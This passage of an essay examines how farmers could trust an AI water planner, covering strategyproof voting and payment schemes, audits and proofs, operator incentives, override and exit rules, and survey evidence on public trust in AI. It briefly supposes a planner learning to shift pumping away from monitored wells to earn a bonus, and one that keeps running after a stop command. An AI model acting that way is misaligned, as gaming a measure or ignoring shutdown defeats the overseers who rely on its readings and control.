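The theorem is closely related to Arrow's. Any strategyproof rule with three or more possible winners yields a group ranking that meets Arrow's other conditions, so by Arrow's theorem somebody is a dictator.

Using chance helps only a little. A planner could pick one ballot at random and follow it, or pick two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Both rules are strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by lying. But Gibbard proved that, when people submit strict rankings, every strategyproof rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules, each of which either gives one person all the influence or allows only two fixed options to win. He called such rules "grossly defective" as a way for a community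 to decide.

The theorem covers rules that use only rankings, so another way out is to make people pay for their influence. The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves each discovered a version of this idea, and Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, explain how it works for public decisions. Everyone reports what a plan is worth to them in money, and the planner adopts the plan if the total is positive. Anyone whose report changes the decision then pays the net cost of that change to everybody else. This is called a pivotal payment. For three farmers, it might look like this:

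| | Reported value of the plan | Total of the other two reports | Decision without this farmer | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +30 | −20 | Reject | 20 |
| Ben | +20 | −10 | Reject | 10 |
| George | −40 | +50 | Adopt | 0 |

The three values add up to +10, so the planner adopts the plan. Ann can't reduce her payment by claiming the plan is worth only 25 to her, because the payment depends on the other two reports. If she claimed less than 20, the planner would reject the plan and she would miss a net gain of 10. George could block the plan by claiming a loss of 60, but then he would pay 50 to avoid a loss of 40. In effect, each farmer can either accept what the others would have decided or change it at a price set by the others' reports, so no farmer can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

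The method also works with more than two options. In an example from Tideman and Tullock, three voters' rankings form the same kind of cycle as the farmers' rankings of the cap, quotas and free pumping, but adding up the reported values still produces a single winner.

However, the payments have to leave the group. If the planner shared the 30 equally among the three farmers, George could report −45 instead of −40. The plan would still go ahead, but Ann would pay 25 and Ben 15, so George's share would rise from 10 to about 13. If the money leaves the group, the three farmers together are 20 worse off than if they had never considered the plan. Both problems shrink in large groups, because one report rarely changes the decision. Tideman and Tullock thought that with more than about 100 voters, even an equal refund would do little harm.

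People can also manipulate the system by coordinating their reports. If Ann and Ben each report +41, the plan would still pass if either one were left out, so neither pays anything. Someone may also have to pay to keep things as they are. If George really stood to lose 60, he would have to pay 50 for the planner to do nothing. Fryxell, in *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, objects that nobody should pay if nothing is produced, and proposes a version that meets this condition for large populations.

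George's loss is the most serious difficulty. He loses 40 and gets nothing, and if the planner promised to cover whatever loss he reported, he would report 49. Pivotal payments therefore give people a reason to report honestly, but they don't ensure that everyone gains. Tideman and Tullock accept this and suggest constitutional limits, such as barring the group from taking someone's property without reasonable compensation. The planner can also base compensation on facts that others can check, such as the date on a tenant's lease instead of her own report of how soon she will leave.

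### Strategyproof training

Developers who train AI systems on people's comparisons face the same problem. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies the same remedy, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, to systems that learn from preferences. Other researchers have looked for training rules that need no payments.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single dishonest participant can make a trained system almost arbitrarily bad. In the proof, one person who disagrees with all the others gains control by pretending to have strong views about a feature that matters to nobody. The paper also proves that, with *k* participants, no strategyproof method (one that gives participants no incentive to lie) can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best achievable welfare.

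The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if no one can gain by misreporting their preferences, a deterministic rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Suppose the rule follows one of ten farmers, who values plan A at 1 and plan B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The rule picks A, for a total value of 1, although B would have given 9.99.

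Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by using a method that is only approximately strategyproof. They estimate how much each person cares about each feature, take the median for each feature, and then choose cautiously to allow for error in the estimates. Exaggerating moves a median much less than it moves an average. The limit on what someone can gain by lying roughly halves when each person makes four times as many comparisons. But the guarantee requires that the system can vary every feature independently, which it can't do in a valley where more flood protection means a bigger dam.

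Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the theorem by assuming that each person's total utility is the sum of their utilities from separate decisions. The planner can then hold a separate vote on each decision, because lying about a decision can only move it away from what the liar wants. It can also pick a person at random for each decision and do what that person wants. The loss of welfare has no upper limit in the worst case, when a few people care intensely and nearly everybody else leans slightly the other way. In the team's data on kidney allocation, food donations, language-model responses and trolley problems, however, the random method lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare.

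The assumption that decisions are separate suits a chatbot better than a planner that deals with systemic effects. For example, a farmer who wants one new reservoir but not two can't say whether she wants the northern one until she knows whether the southern one will be built.

Lies also become harder to identify over decades. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that workers' true preferences are hidden and may change, so a platform has trouble detecting misreports. If George reported −40 last year and reports −60 this year, he may have lied or changed his mind, perhaps because of something the planner did. People who report honestly can also be poorly informed. Tideman and Tullock point out that people have little reason to study a question when their own answer will probably not affect the result.

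### Published objectives, audits and proofs

Even if every report is honest, the farmers need to know that the planner does what the operator claims. They could check in several ways:

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published objective | What the operator says the planner pursues | Whether the planner pursues it |
| Audit | Whether a sample of decisions follows the rule, given the recorded data | Whether the data are right, and what the planner will do after its next update |
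| Mathematical proof | That the planner meets a stated condition in every case the model covers | Whether the model of consequences fits the valley |

None of these checks covers whose preferences should count. A planner that ignores the farmers' successors could have a published objective, pass every audit and meet every condition that the operator proves, and still drain the aquifer.

Hall and colleagues want control engineers, who already certify that their systems are stable, to certify that automated systems meet their social objectives too. But the basic conditions they place on a planner guarantee only that some score represents its rankings. The conditions don't determine which score, so a planner can be correctly certified as meeting an objective that the farmers would reject.

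A published objective may also reveal less than it seems to, as the hidden vote in chatbot training shows. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first clean their data by replacing people's split judgements on each pair with the majority view, which changes the hidden rule from the Borda count to one that ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Two operators could therefore publish the same training objective but use different voting rules. Later training can also magnify small errors. In the standard method, if one response scores *g* higher than another, training multiplies its relative odds by *e*^(*cg*), where *c* measures how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores. With *c* at 10, a mistaken gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the wrong response relative to the right one by about 20. Farmers therefore need someone to test the finished planner as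 well as read its objective.

Audits are best at catching faults in decisions that the planner makes often. If an operator tampers with 1% of many thousands of daily allotments, an auditor who checks 100 at random has a 37% chance of missing all the tampering. Checking 300 reduces that chance to 5%. An auditor can't sample a one-time decision, such as where to build a dam, so the farmers need someone with a different model to repeat the whole analysis. They should also choose the auditor themselves, because an auditor who depends on the operator for work has a reason to be lenient.

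A proof can cover cases that no auditor would think of trying, but it holds only if the model's assumptions are true. Suppose the operator proves that the store will never fall below 20 units if every farm pumps one unit a year, and the proof assumes that rain adds 10 units a year. If rain adds only 9, the store falls by one unit a year and passes 20 after 80 years, even though the proof contains no mathematical error. A proof would deserve more trust if it were about a planner that measures the store every year and cuts pumping as the level approaches 20. Such a proof would assume less, because the planner could keep the store from falling below 20 without knowing the rainfall. It would still have to assume that the sensors work, the farmers obey, and the planner can cut pumping far enough.

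### The track record

A farmer who can't follow proofs might ask how the planner's earlier plans turned out. Suppose she wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its plans fail. A planner that fails exactly 5% of the time succeeds *n* times in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. That probability is about 5.1% for 58 plans and 4.8% for 59, so she needs to see 59 independent plans succeed in a row. If one plan fails, she needs 93 plans in total, with the other 92 succeeding.

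Each success also takes a long time to observe. In the valley, restraint doesn't overtake pumping until after year 16, so 59 such plans, one after another, would take 944 years. An operator could run the planner in 59 valleys at once and have the results in 16 years, but the results might not be independent. If the planner overestimates rainfall everywhere, a run of wet years would hide the mistake in all 59 valleys until the next drought. The operator would also have replaced the planner with newer versions by then, so the record would be for a version nobody used any more.

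Raz's test makes the problem easier, because the farmer only has to compare the planner with what she would do without it. If she thinks the valley's own arrangements would fail half the time, she only needs to know that the planner succeeds more than half the time, not that it fails less than 5% of the time. Five independent successes in a row would show this with 95% confidence, but five long plans take decades to observe. A count of successes also doesn't reflect how bad a failure would be, so she should demand much more evidence before letting the planner do something that nobody can undo.

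An operator might instead offer short-term results, some of which are good evidence. If the planner correctly predicts the water level for each of the next three years, then the model it uses to predict when the water will run out has passed a test. A wrong prediction is even more informative, because it can show within a year that the model is wrong, while correct ones can't show that the model will still be right in year 20.

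Other short-term results are misleading. Farm income is easy to measure and seems to be what the farmers care about, but for the first ten years it is 13 under pumping and 10 under restraint. Judged by income, a planner that recommended pumping would appear to succeed until the aquifer was empty. Doctors were similarly misled when they gave heart patients certain drugs because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which tended to precede fatal ones. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested these drugs in the late 1980s and found that two of them increased deaths.

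A short-term measure is a good substitute for a long-term result if the result depends on it and the planner has no other way to do harm. The water level meets this standard for predicting when the water will run out, but not for predicting whether the farmers will still want to farm. The measure also has to stay independent of the planner. If the operator earns a bonus for high readings at three wells, the planner may learn to move pumping away from those wells. The valley should therefore keep some test wells whose readings the planner never receives.

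### The operator's interests

The valley's operator might charge half a unit of money for each unit of water. If all ten farms pump two units a year, it earns 10 a year for ten years, until the aquifer runs dry. Each farm then pumps one unit of rain a year, and the operator earns 5 a year, the same as it would have earned every year under restraint. Draining the aquifer therefore earns the operator an extra 50, but leaves each farmer who stays for 30 years worse off by 70.

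Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect conflicts of this kind to defeat any impartial planner for humanity, and would rather design arrangements that work among largely self-interested parties than depend on a single unusually benevolent one. This is good advice at any scale, but it is easier to follow in a valley, where the farmers can insist on a flat yearly fee that removes the operator's gain from extra pumping. Nobody could set such terms for a company whose planner ran the world.

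The law could also impose fiduciary duties on the operator, like those of a trustee. A trustee must put the beneficiaries first, avoid conflicts of interest unless the beneficiaries knowingly agree to them, and give up any unauthorised profit. An operator with these duties would have to disclose the fee's effect before the farmers signed, and a court could make it hand over what it earned by draining the aquifer. A trustee must also be fair to both present and future beneficiaries, since a fund often pays income to one person for life and then passes to somebody else. The valley's owners and their successors are in much the same position.

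But a duty to be fair to two groups doesn't determine how to weigh them, so a court would still have to answer the questions about standing and discounting. A court also acts only if someone sues. People who don't yet exist can't sue, and a farmer who sues needs to understand what the planner did. If the operator is a company, its directors also have duties to the company, and the law would need to specify which duties come first.

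Public ownership removes the private investors but not the operator's interests. A public agency depends on ministers who face elections long before an aquifer runs dry, and it may want revenue or farm output as much as any company does. From the 1960s, Soviet planners diverted much of the flow of the two rivers that fed the Aral Sea, mainly to grow cotton, and the sea lost most of its water. If a private company had diverted the rivers, the people who lived on the shore could at least have asked the state to intervene. If the farmers own the operator, they can remove its managers, but this doesn't protect the villagers or the farmers' successors.

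O'Neill has suggested that people who want to be trusted should make themselves vulnerable to those whose trust they seek, as a shop does when it promises to take back goods without asking why. An operator could deposit money that the farmers would receive if the store fell faster than the planner had forecast. This would give the operator a reason to take the farmers' interests seriously, as Hardin's account requires, that doesn't depend on anybody's goodwill. The farmers would have to write the terms carefully, because the operator could also protect its deposit by making overly cautious forecasts.

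### Appeal, override and exit

If the farmers can correct the planner's mistakes, they need less confidence that it won't make any. An appeal lets one farmer challenge a decision that affects her, but it has to be decided in time, since a ruling in November doesn't help a farmer whose trees died in August. The planner can hold back a little water each year so that an appeal panel can grant provisional allotments while it considers a case. The panel also needs authority to change the data or the model, because the planner will give the same answer if it repeats its calculation with the same inputs.

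An override lets outsiders cancel the planner's decisions or shut it down. But if shutting it down returns the valley to free pumping, the farmers will hesitate to use the override even when they should. They can avoid this by agreeing in advance that the last approved limit stays in force, and by keeping someone on staff who can run the pumps by hand. The override should also disconnect the planner from the pumps rather than only send it a stop command, in case it keeps running.

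An override can also destroy a long-term plan. If a simple majority can raise the limit in any year, farmers who are about to leave may vote to pump more, and even patient farmers may keep postponing restraint. The valley's farmers could make it easy to block irreversible actions by the planner but harder to relax the limit, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority and a year's delay. This would protect the water from short-term impatience, but it would also make an unnecessarily strict limit hard to change.

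Exit, the freedom to leave, is often the best protection against a bad operator, because people can use it without persuading anyone else. But if a farm can leave the plan and keep pumping, free exit ruins the plan. A farm that leaves pumps two units, while the rest hold back:

| Farms that have left | Years until the store is empty | 30-year total for a farm that left | 30-year total for a farm that stayed |
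|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | | 300 |
| 1 | 100 | 390 | 300 |
| 5 | 20 | 310 | 250 |
| 9 | 11 | 239 | 206 |
| 10 | 10 | 230 | |

However many farms have left the plan, each remaining farm does better by leaving too. When nine have left, for example, the last one gets 206 by staying and 230 by leaving. All ten end up with 230, although each could have had 300. Their departures wouldn't show that the planner was bad, because farmers would leave a perfect planner for the same reason.

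Selling up does no such damage if the limit applies to the land, because it then binds the buyer too. The plan can also let a farm withdraw for a charge of more than 3 a year, enough to cancel its gain from the second unit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that good institutions keep people cooperating by making them worse off if they leave. But a charge that keeps farmers in a good plan also keeps them under a bad operator, who then no longer has to fear losing them.

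The valley can deal with this by separating the limit from the operator. No farm may opt out of the limit while it keeps pumping, but the farmers can together dismiss the operator with a year's notice and hire another, with the limit still in force. For dismissal to be a real threat, the valley has to own the well records and a working copy of the planner's model. If the operator owned them, farmers who dismissed it would have to start again without knowing how much water they had.

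## What people trust in practice, and whether that trust is well placed

Few farmers will read a proof or check an auditor's sample before deciding whether to trust a planner. Most will judge it by what they have seen of AI systems, the companies that build them, and the politicians who would otherwise be in charge. O'Neill wants people to trust those who are trustworthy, but surveys and experiments suggest that trust also depends on things such as whether people were asked for their opinion.

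### Chatbots, companies and politicians

The Collective Intelligence Project, the non-profit that worked with Anthropic on its public constitution, surveys about 1,000 people around the world every two months. The best-known finding in *How the World Lives with AI*, its summary of the 2025 surveys, is that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. That figure probably comes from two separate questions rather than a direct comparison. According to both Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* and Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025), 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. If so, the share who trust their chatbot but not their representatives could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusts officials also trusts chatbots, to 58%, if nobody trusts both.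 When the project asked directly whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their representatives, 37% agreed.

The surveys also found that 55% of people trusted chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 15.5% distrusted chatbots and 36.9% distrusted companies. The wording may explain part of this gap, because the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* shows that people judged whether chatbots act in their best interests, but whether companies "do what is right". A company can retrain its chatbot whenever it likes, so someone who trusts the chatbot but not the company is counting on the company not to use that power. A farmer who trusted a planner but not its operator would depend on the operator in the same way.

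For its ninth round, in 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project put more detailed questions about democracy to 1,103 people in 69 countries:

| Statement or option | Share who agreed or chose it |
|---|---|
| AI could make better decisions on my behalf than my representatives | 36.6% |
| For community decisions, I want an AI that helps me understand while I decide | 49.7% |
| For community decisions, I want a human to decide for me | 8.4% |
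| For community decisions, I want an AI to decide for me | 3.7% |
| AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately | 65.8% |
| AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decides more accurately | 70.6% |

At least nine in ten of the people who thought AI could decide better than their representatives still did not choose to have an AI decide for them. These answers are consistent, because someone can have a low opinion of politicians without wanting a machine to replace them. Few people wanted a human to decide for them either, so most of the resistance seems to be against handing over decisions at all. Nearly half said a main reason they stayed out of community decisions was that their view would change nothing.

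The last two rows suggest that an operator may struggle to win people over with better forecasts. About two thirds of people said no even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately. People in every demographic group widely supported the explanation that humans should decide because humans live with the results. This is close to the third view, that the right to decide belongs to the people who must live under the decision, and that accuracy doesn't transfer this right.

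Participants seem more open to a planner with a limited job. A third would rather have an AI apply existing rules quickly than attend a longer meeting, and 38% would use AI to look for common ground whenever it might be useful. Only 13.5% would base new rules on that common ground. Many people might therefore accept a planner that divided the water under a limit the farmers had chosen, but not one that chose the limit.

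### Who answered

The project describes its survey as a structured dialogue rather than a nationally representative poll. It recruits through Prolific, an online panel, so people without reliable internet access couldn't take part. In the ninth round, 67% of the sample were under 35. Participants were also more urban and more used to digital technology than the world's population.

The age mix of a sample alone can make a large difference to a survey's overall result. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) describes a Dutch survey in which 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 8.4% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of older people. If the three groups were the same size, the overall figure would be 10.5%. If 67% of the sample were in the youngest group and the rest were split equally between the other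 two, it would be 13.9%, about a third higher.

The people behind the project also have views of their own. Its co-founder Divya Siddarth, in *AI + Democracy*, proposes personal AI agents and large-scale preference aggregation as parts of a future democracy. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but they depend on which options people were given. "An AI that helps me understand while I decide" is easy to agree with because people give up nothing by choosing it.

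National polls find much less trust. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whether the people or organisations leading AI development represent their interests:

| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They represent my interests | 5% | 5% |
| They do not | 37% | 47% |
| I don't know enough to say | 54% | 46% |

As people became more willing to give an opinion, the number who felt represented stayed the same. These results come from a telephone poll of 1,397 randomly selected adults, so they are a better guide to American opinion than an online panel. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, similarly writes that most American voters don't trust AI company leaders to decide in society's best interests.

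YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans trust AI little or not at all, almost the reverse of the Collective Intelligence Project's result for chatbots. Part of the gap reflects differences between countries. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) describes trust as stable or rising in most countries outside the English-speaking world. Part of it probably comes from the wording, since "AI" can bring to mind job losses and data centres rather than the chatbots people use.

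Comparisons with politicians depend just as much on the question. Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* describes a poll in which 37% of Americans trusted AI searches to give reliable information and 31% trusted information from the government. But in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, voters found candidates more trustworthy than AI as sources of political information, by 36% to 14%. Neither poll covered who should make decisions, so neither is evidence that people want a planner.

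### When people use AI anyway

People often use systems they say they distrust. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of Americans had used AI to research something, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most of the time. Using it anyway can be sensible if they check what it tells them. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots for political information in the week before the 2024 election. Given the finding in the paper's title, they were probably no worse informed than if they had searched the internet themselves.

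Asking a chatbot how to vote is riskier. The Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots before the country's 2025 election and found that they often recommended the same two parties whatever the user asked (AFP, *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog*, 2025). A user might have thought the recommendation reflected their own views, and could have discovered the problem only by comparing it with other people's.

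Many people would like a human to check what an AI system does. When Quinnipiac's pollsters asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted both to read theirs, and 3% wanted the AI alone. But adding a human reader may not improve accuracy. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to lose accuracy when the AI was better than the human, because people sometimes overruled it when it was right. Patients might still reasonably accept some extra errors in return for a person who can explain the result and answer for it.

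### Twelve people and their energy agents

A planner for thousands of people couldn't interview everyone about every decision, so it might consult AI agents that stand in for them. In Fell's *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), twelve people in Britain, recruited through Prolific, helped design agents that would represent them in decisions about home energy.

Each participant completed a survey about their values, personality, home and finances, and GPT-5 used it to write a description of them. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description, answered three questions about energy policy, and then saw how their agent had answered the same questions. If the answers differed a lot, the system revised the description and the agent answered again. Afterwards, participants and agents separately answered questions about five new situations.

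Ten of the twelve strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. The separate answers were less impressive. Some agents chose the same side as their person throughout, while others were wrong nearly every time. The agents also differed from people in consistent ways:

- People sometimes said they neither supported nor opposed a proposal, but agents never did.
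- Agents held "strong" views more often.
- Agents gave similar answers to one another, even where people disagreed widely.
- People mentioned a sick child or a television programme, while agents talked about choice and transparency.

The agents did best when people agreed with one another, because a generic answer was then right for most of them. They did badly on a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the person opposed it. The interviews hadn't covered cars, and the agents apparently fell back on what a reasonable person might say about managing the grid.

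Errors that all favor the same side can change a collective decision even when most agents are accurate. Suppose 45 of 100 residents support slower charging and 55 oppose it. If the agents of 11 opponents wrongly support it and every other agent is right, the proposal wins by 56 to 44. Residents could truthfully say that the agents are right 89% of the time, but a planner that relied on those agents would still adopt a proposal that most residents oppose.

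Fell suggests several reasons why participants trusted their agents anyway. They saw only the three practice questions, on which the system kept revising the agent until the agent did well. They may have liked the agent more because they helped to make it. They may have recognised themselves in statements that would fit almost anybody, as people do with horoscopes. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own. One participant wanted a discount for poorer households to depend on when they used electricity, to discourage them from sitting and watching television all day. The agent's answer mentioned how hard it would be for such households to change their habits, and the participant said it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

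This may be learning, if the participant thought of something new and was glad of it, or preference shift, if they wanted to appear considerate. Half of the Collective Intelligence Project's participants said they wanted an AI system that explains the issues and leaves the decision to them, and the same doubt applies to that system. If its explanations favor one option, they will lead people to it even though people make the decision themselves.

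Fell calls participation an "overtrust engine" because it produces confidence whether or not the agent deserves it. His study makes that plausible but can't establish it. It covered only twelve people and one AI model, so it can't show how common the problem is. It also had no comparison group of people using agents they hadn't helped to design, who might have trusted those agents just as much. And people give different answers to unfamiliar questions from one week to the next, so some of the agents' apparent errors may reflect participants changing their minds.

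At first, all of Fell's participants wanted an agent that gave advice and acted only with permission. About eight in ten people in the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* took a similar position, even if asking permission made the system slower. Requiring permission is a sensible safeguard, but Fell's participants were interested in agents partly because they found energy tariffs tedious, and people who are bored by a subject are likely to approve whatever the agent suggests.

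### Giving away food in Pittsburgh

*WeBuildAI*, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, describes a more successful case. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops to organisations that need it. The charity has to decide where each donation goes, and the nearest organisation is often not the neediest.

Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each helped build models of their own views. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food, and a program learned a scoring rule from each person's choices. Participants could also write a rule themselves, then pick whichever rule represented them better. For each donation, each model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings with the Borda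 count. The participants also decided how much weight each group should have, and gave the most to the staff.

Lee and colleagues studied a small planner that aggregates people's preferences to distribute a charity's food, though it looks only one delivery ahead. Participants felt confident that the models represented them, and Lee and colleagues found that the system distributed food more fairly than the staff had. Through the process, the charity also learned that its staff made inconsistent decisions.

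Trust in this system is better supported than trust in Fell's agents, because the researchers could compare its recommendations with real past deliveries. The task was also easier, because the models weighed a short list of measurable facts, all of which participants had considered when they built them. Fell's agents had to answer questions about cars after an interview that never mentioned cars. But Lee and colleagues consulted everyone who built a model, so we can't tell from their study how much of the participants' confidence came from being consulted and how much from seeing a system that worked.

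### Rejecting algorithms and trusting them too much

Psychologists have studied how seeing a system work affects people's trust in it, and their results seem to conflict. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make predictions for money, such as how well business students would do. They could bet on a statistical model or on a human forecaster. People who had watched the model at work were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the human. The model still made some mistakes, and people seemed to forgive a human's mistakes more easily.

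Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). People gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Professional forecasters, however, gave the algorithm's advice less weight and were less accurate as a result.

The two findings are compatible, because most people in the second set of experiments hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. Trust also depends on how the human and the algorithm are described. In 2021, Yoyo Hou and Malte Jung produced both aversion and appreciation in similar experiments by changing only those descriptions, and people relied more on whichever sounded more expert. A company that sells planners will therefore find it cheaper to increase trust by improving the description than by improving the planner.

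People can also keep trusting a machine after seeing it fail. In a 2016 experiment, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half of them had just watched it guide people badly. Frightened people in an emergency have little time to think, so the experiment doesn't show how farmers would treat a planner over ten years. But it suggests that people may be least critical of a planner during a drought, when its mistakes would do the most harm.

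Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and it made little difference whether they could change them a lot or only slightly. They earned more by using the model because its forecasts were better than their own. But a small amount of control would presumably reassure people just as well if the model were bad. An operator could let every farmer change her allotment by 1%, and the farmers might trust the planner more even though this did nothing to protect the aquifer.

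### Reliability or being consulted

There is some evidence that being consulted increases trust, though it is only correlational. In an international survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 69% of people who felt they had a say in what their government does had high or moderately high trust in it, compared with 22% of those who felt they had none. Cibrario (2025), in *Harnessing AI Tools for More and Better Citizen Participation in Policymaking*, adds that trust varies more with people's sense of political influence and their party loyalties than with their income or other background. But people whose party is in power may feel heard because they already trust the government, and governments that listen may be trusted because they also govern better.

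In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task with a target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only after it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still rated it fairer than those who had no say did. People therefore value having influence, and they also value being asked when their answer can have no effect.

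This effect may wear off if people notice that nobody listens. The students took part only once, so they had no time to become cynical. Gordon has helped American local governments run public meetings for nearly two decades. In *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (2026), he writes that these governments collect residents' opinions and then do little with them, which he thinks makes distrust worse.

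Experience can build trust as well. The people who preferred the Habermas Machine's statements, or voted for the rule that Democratic AI designed, had at least seen what they were choosing. The Collective Intelligence Project guesses that people trust chatbots because they are responsive and reliable. People can tell within seconds that a chatbot is responsive, but they might need twenty years to find out that its advice about an aquifer was wrong.

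To tell the two apart, researchers would need to vary reliability and consultation independently. They could use a computer game based on the valley, in which each participant runs one farm, simulated neighbours run the other nine, and a year lasts a minute. A planner would advise everybody how much to pump. Chance would determine whether a participant got an accurate planner or one with poor forecasts, and whether the planner asked for their priorities first. The researchers would then record how often people followed its advice. These invented figures show what different explanations would predict:

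| If trust depends on | Accurate, not asked | Accurate, asked | Poor, not asked | Poor, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability only | 70% | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Being consulted only | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Each separately | 55% | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Reliability, unless people are consulted | 70% | 70% | 40% | 70% |

The bottom row shows Fell's worry that consultation would not help a good planner and would stop people from noticing when a planner is bad.

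A further group should answer the planner's questions and have their answers ignored. The researchers could do this without lying by telling everyone they consult that a coin toss decides whether the planner uses their answers. If people followed the planner just as often when it ignored their answers, being asked would be enough to get them to follow it. The researchers should also count separately how often people follow good and bad advice, since well-placed trust means following good advice and rejecting bad advice.

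Such a study would have to be large. Researchers need nearly 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people who follow the planner. Detecting an effect of consultation that is ten points larger with a bad planner than with a good one takes about four times as many people in total, or just over 3,000.

The timing of the results would matter as much as the averages. In the first few rounds, participants would know whether the planner had consulted them but not whether its forecasts were accurate, so consultation should influence them most then. Those rounds last a few minutes in a game, but the farmers in the valley would wait 16 years to benefit from restraint. An operator who consulted them attentively could keep their trust for most of that time even if the planner was wrong about the water.
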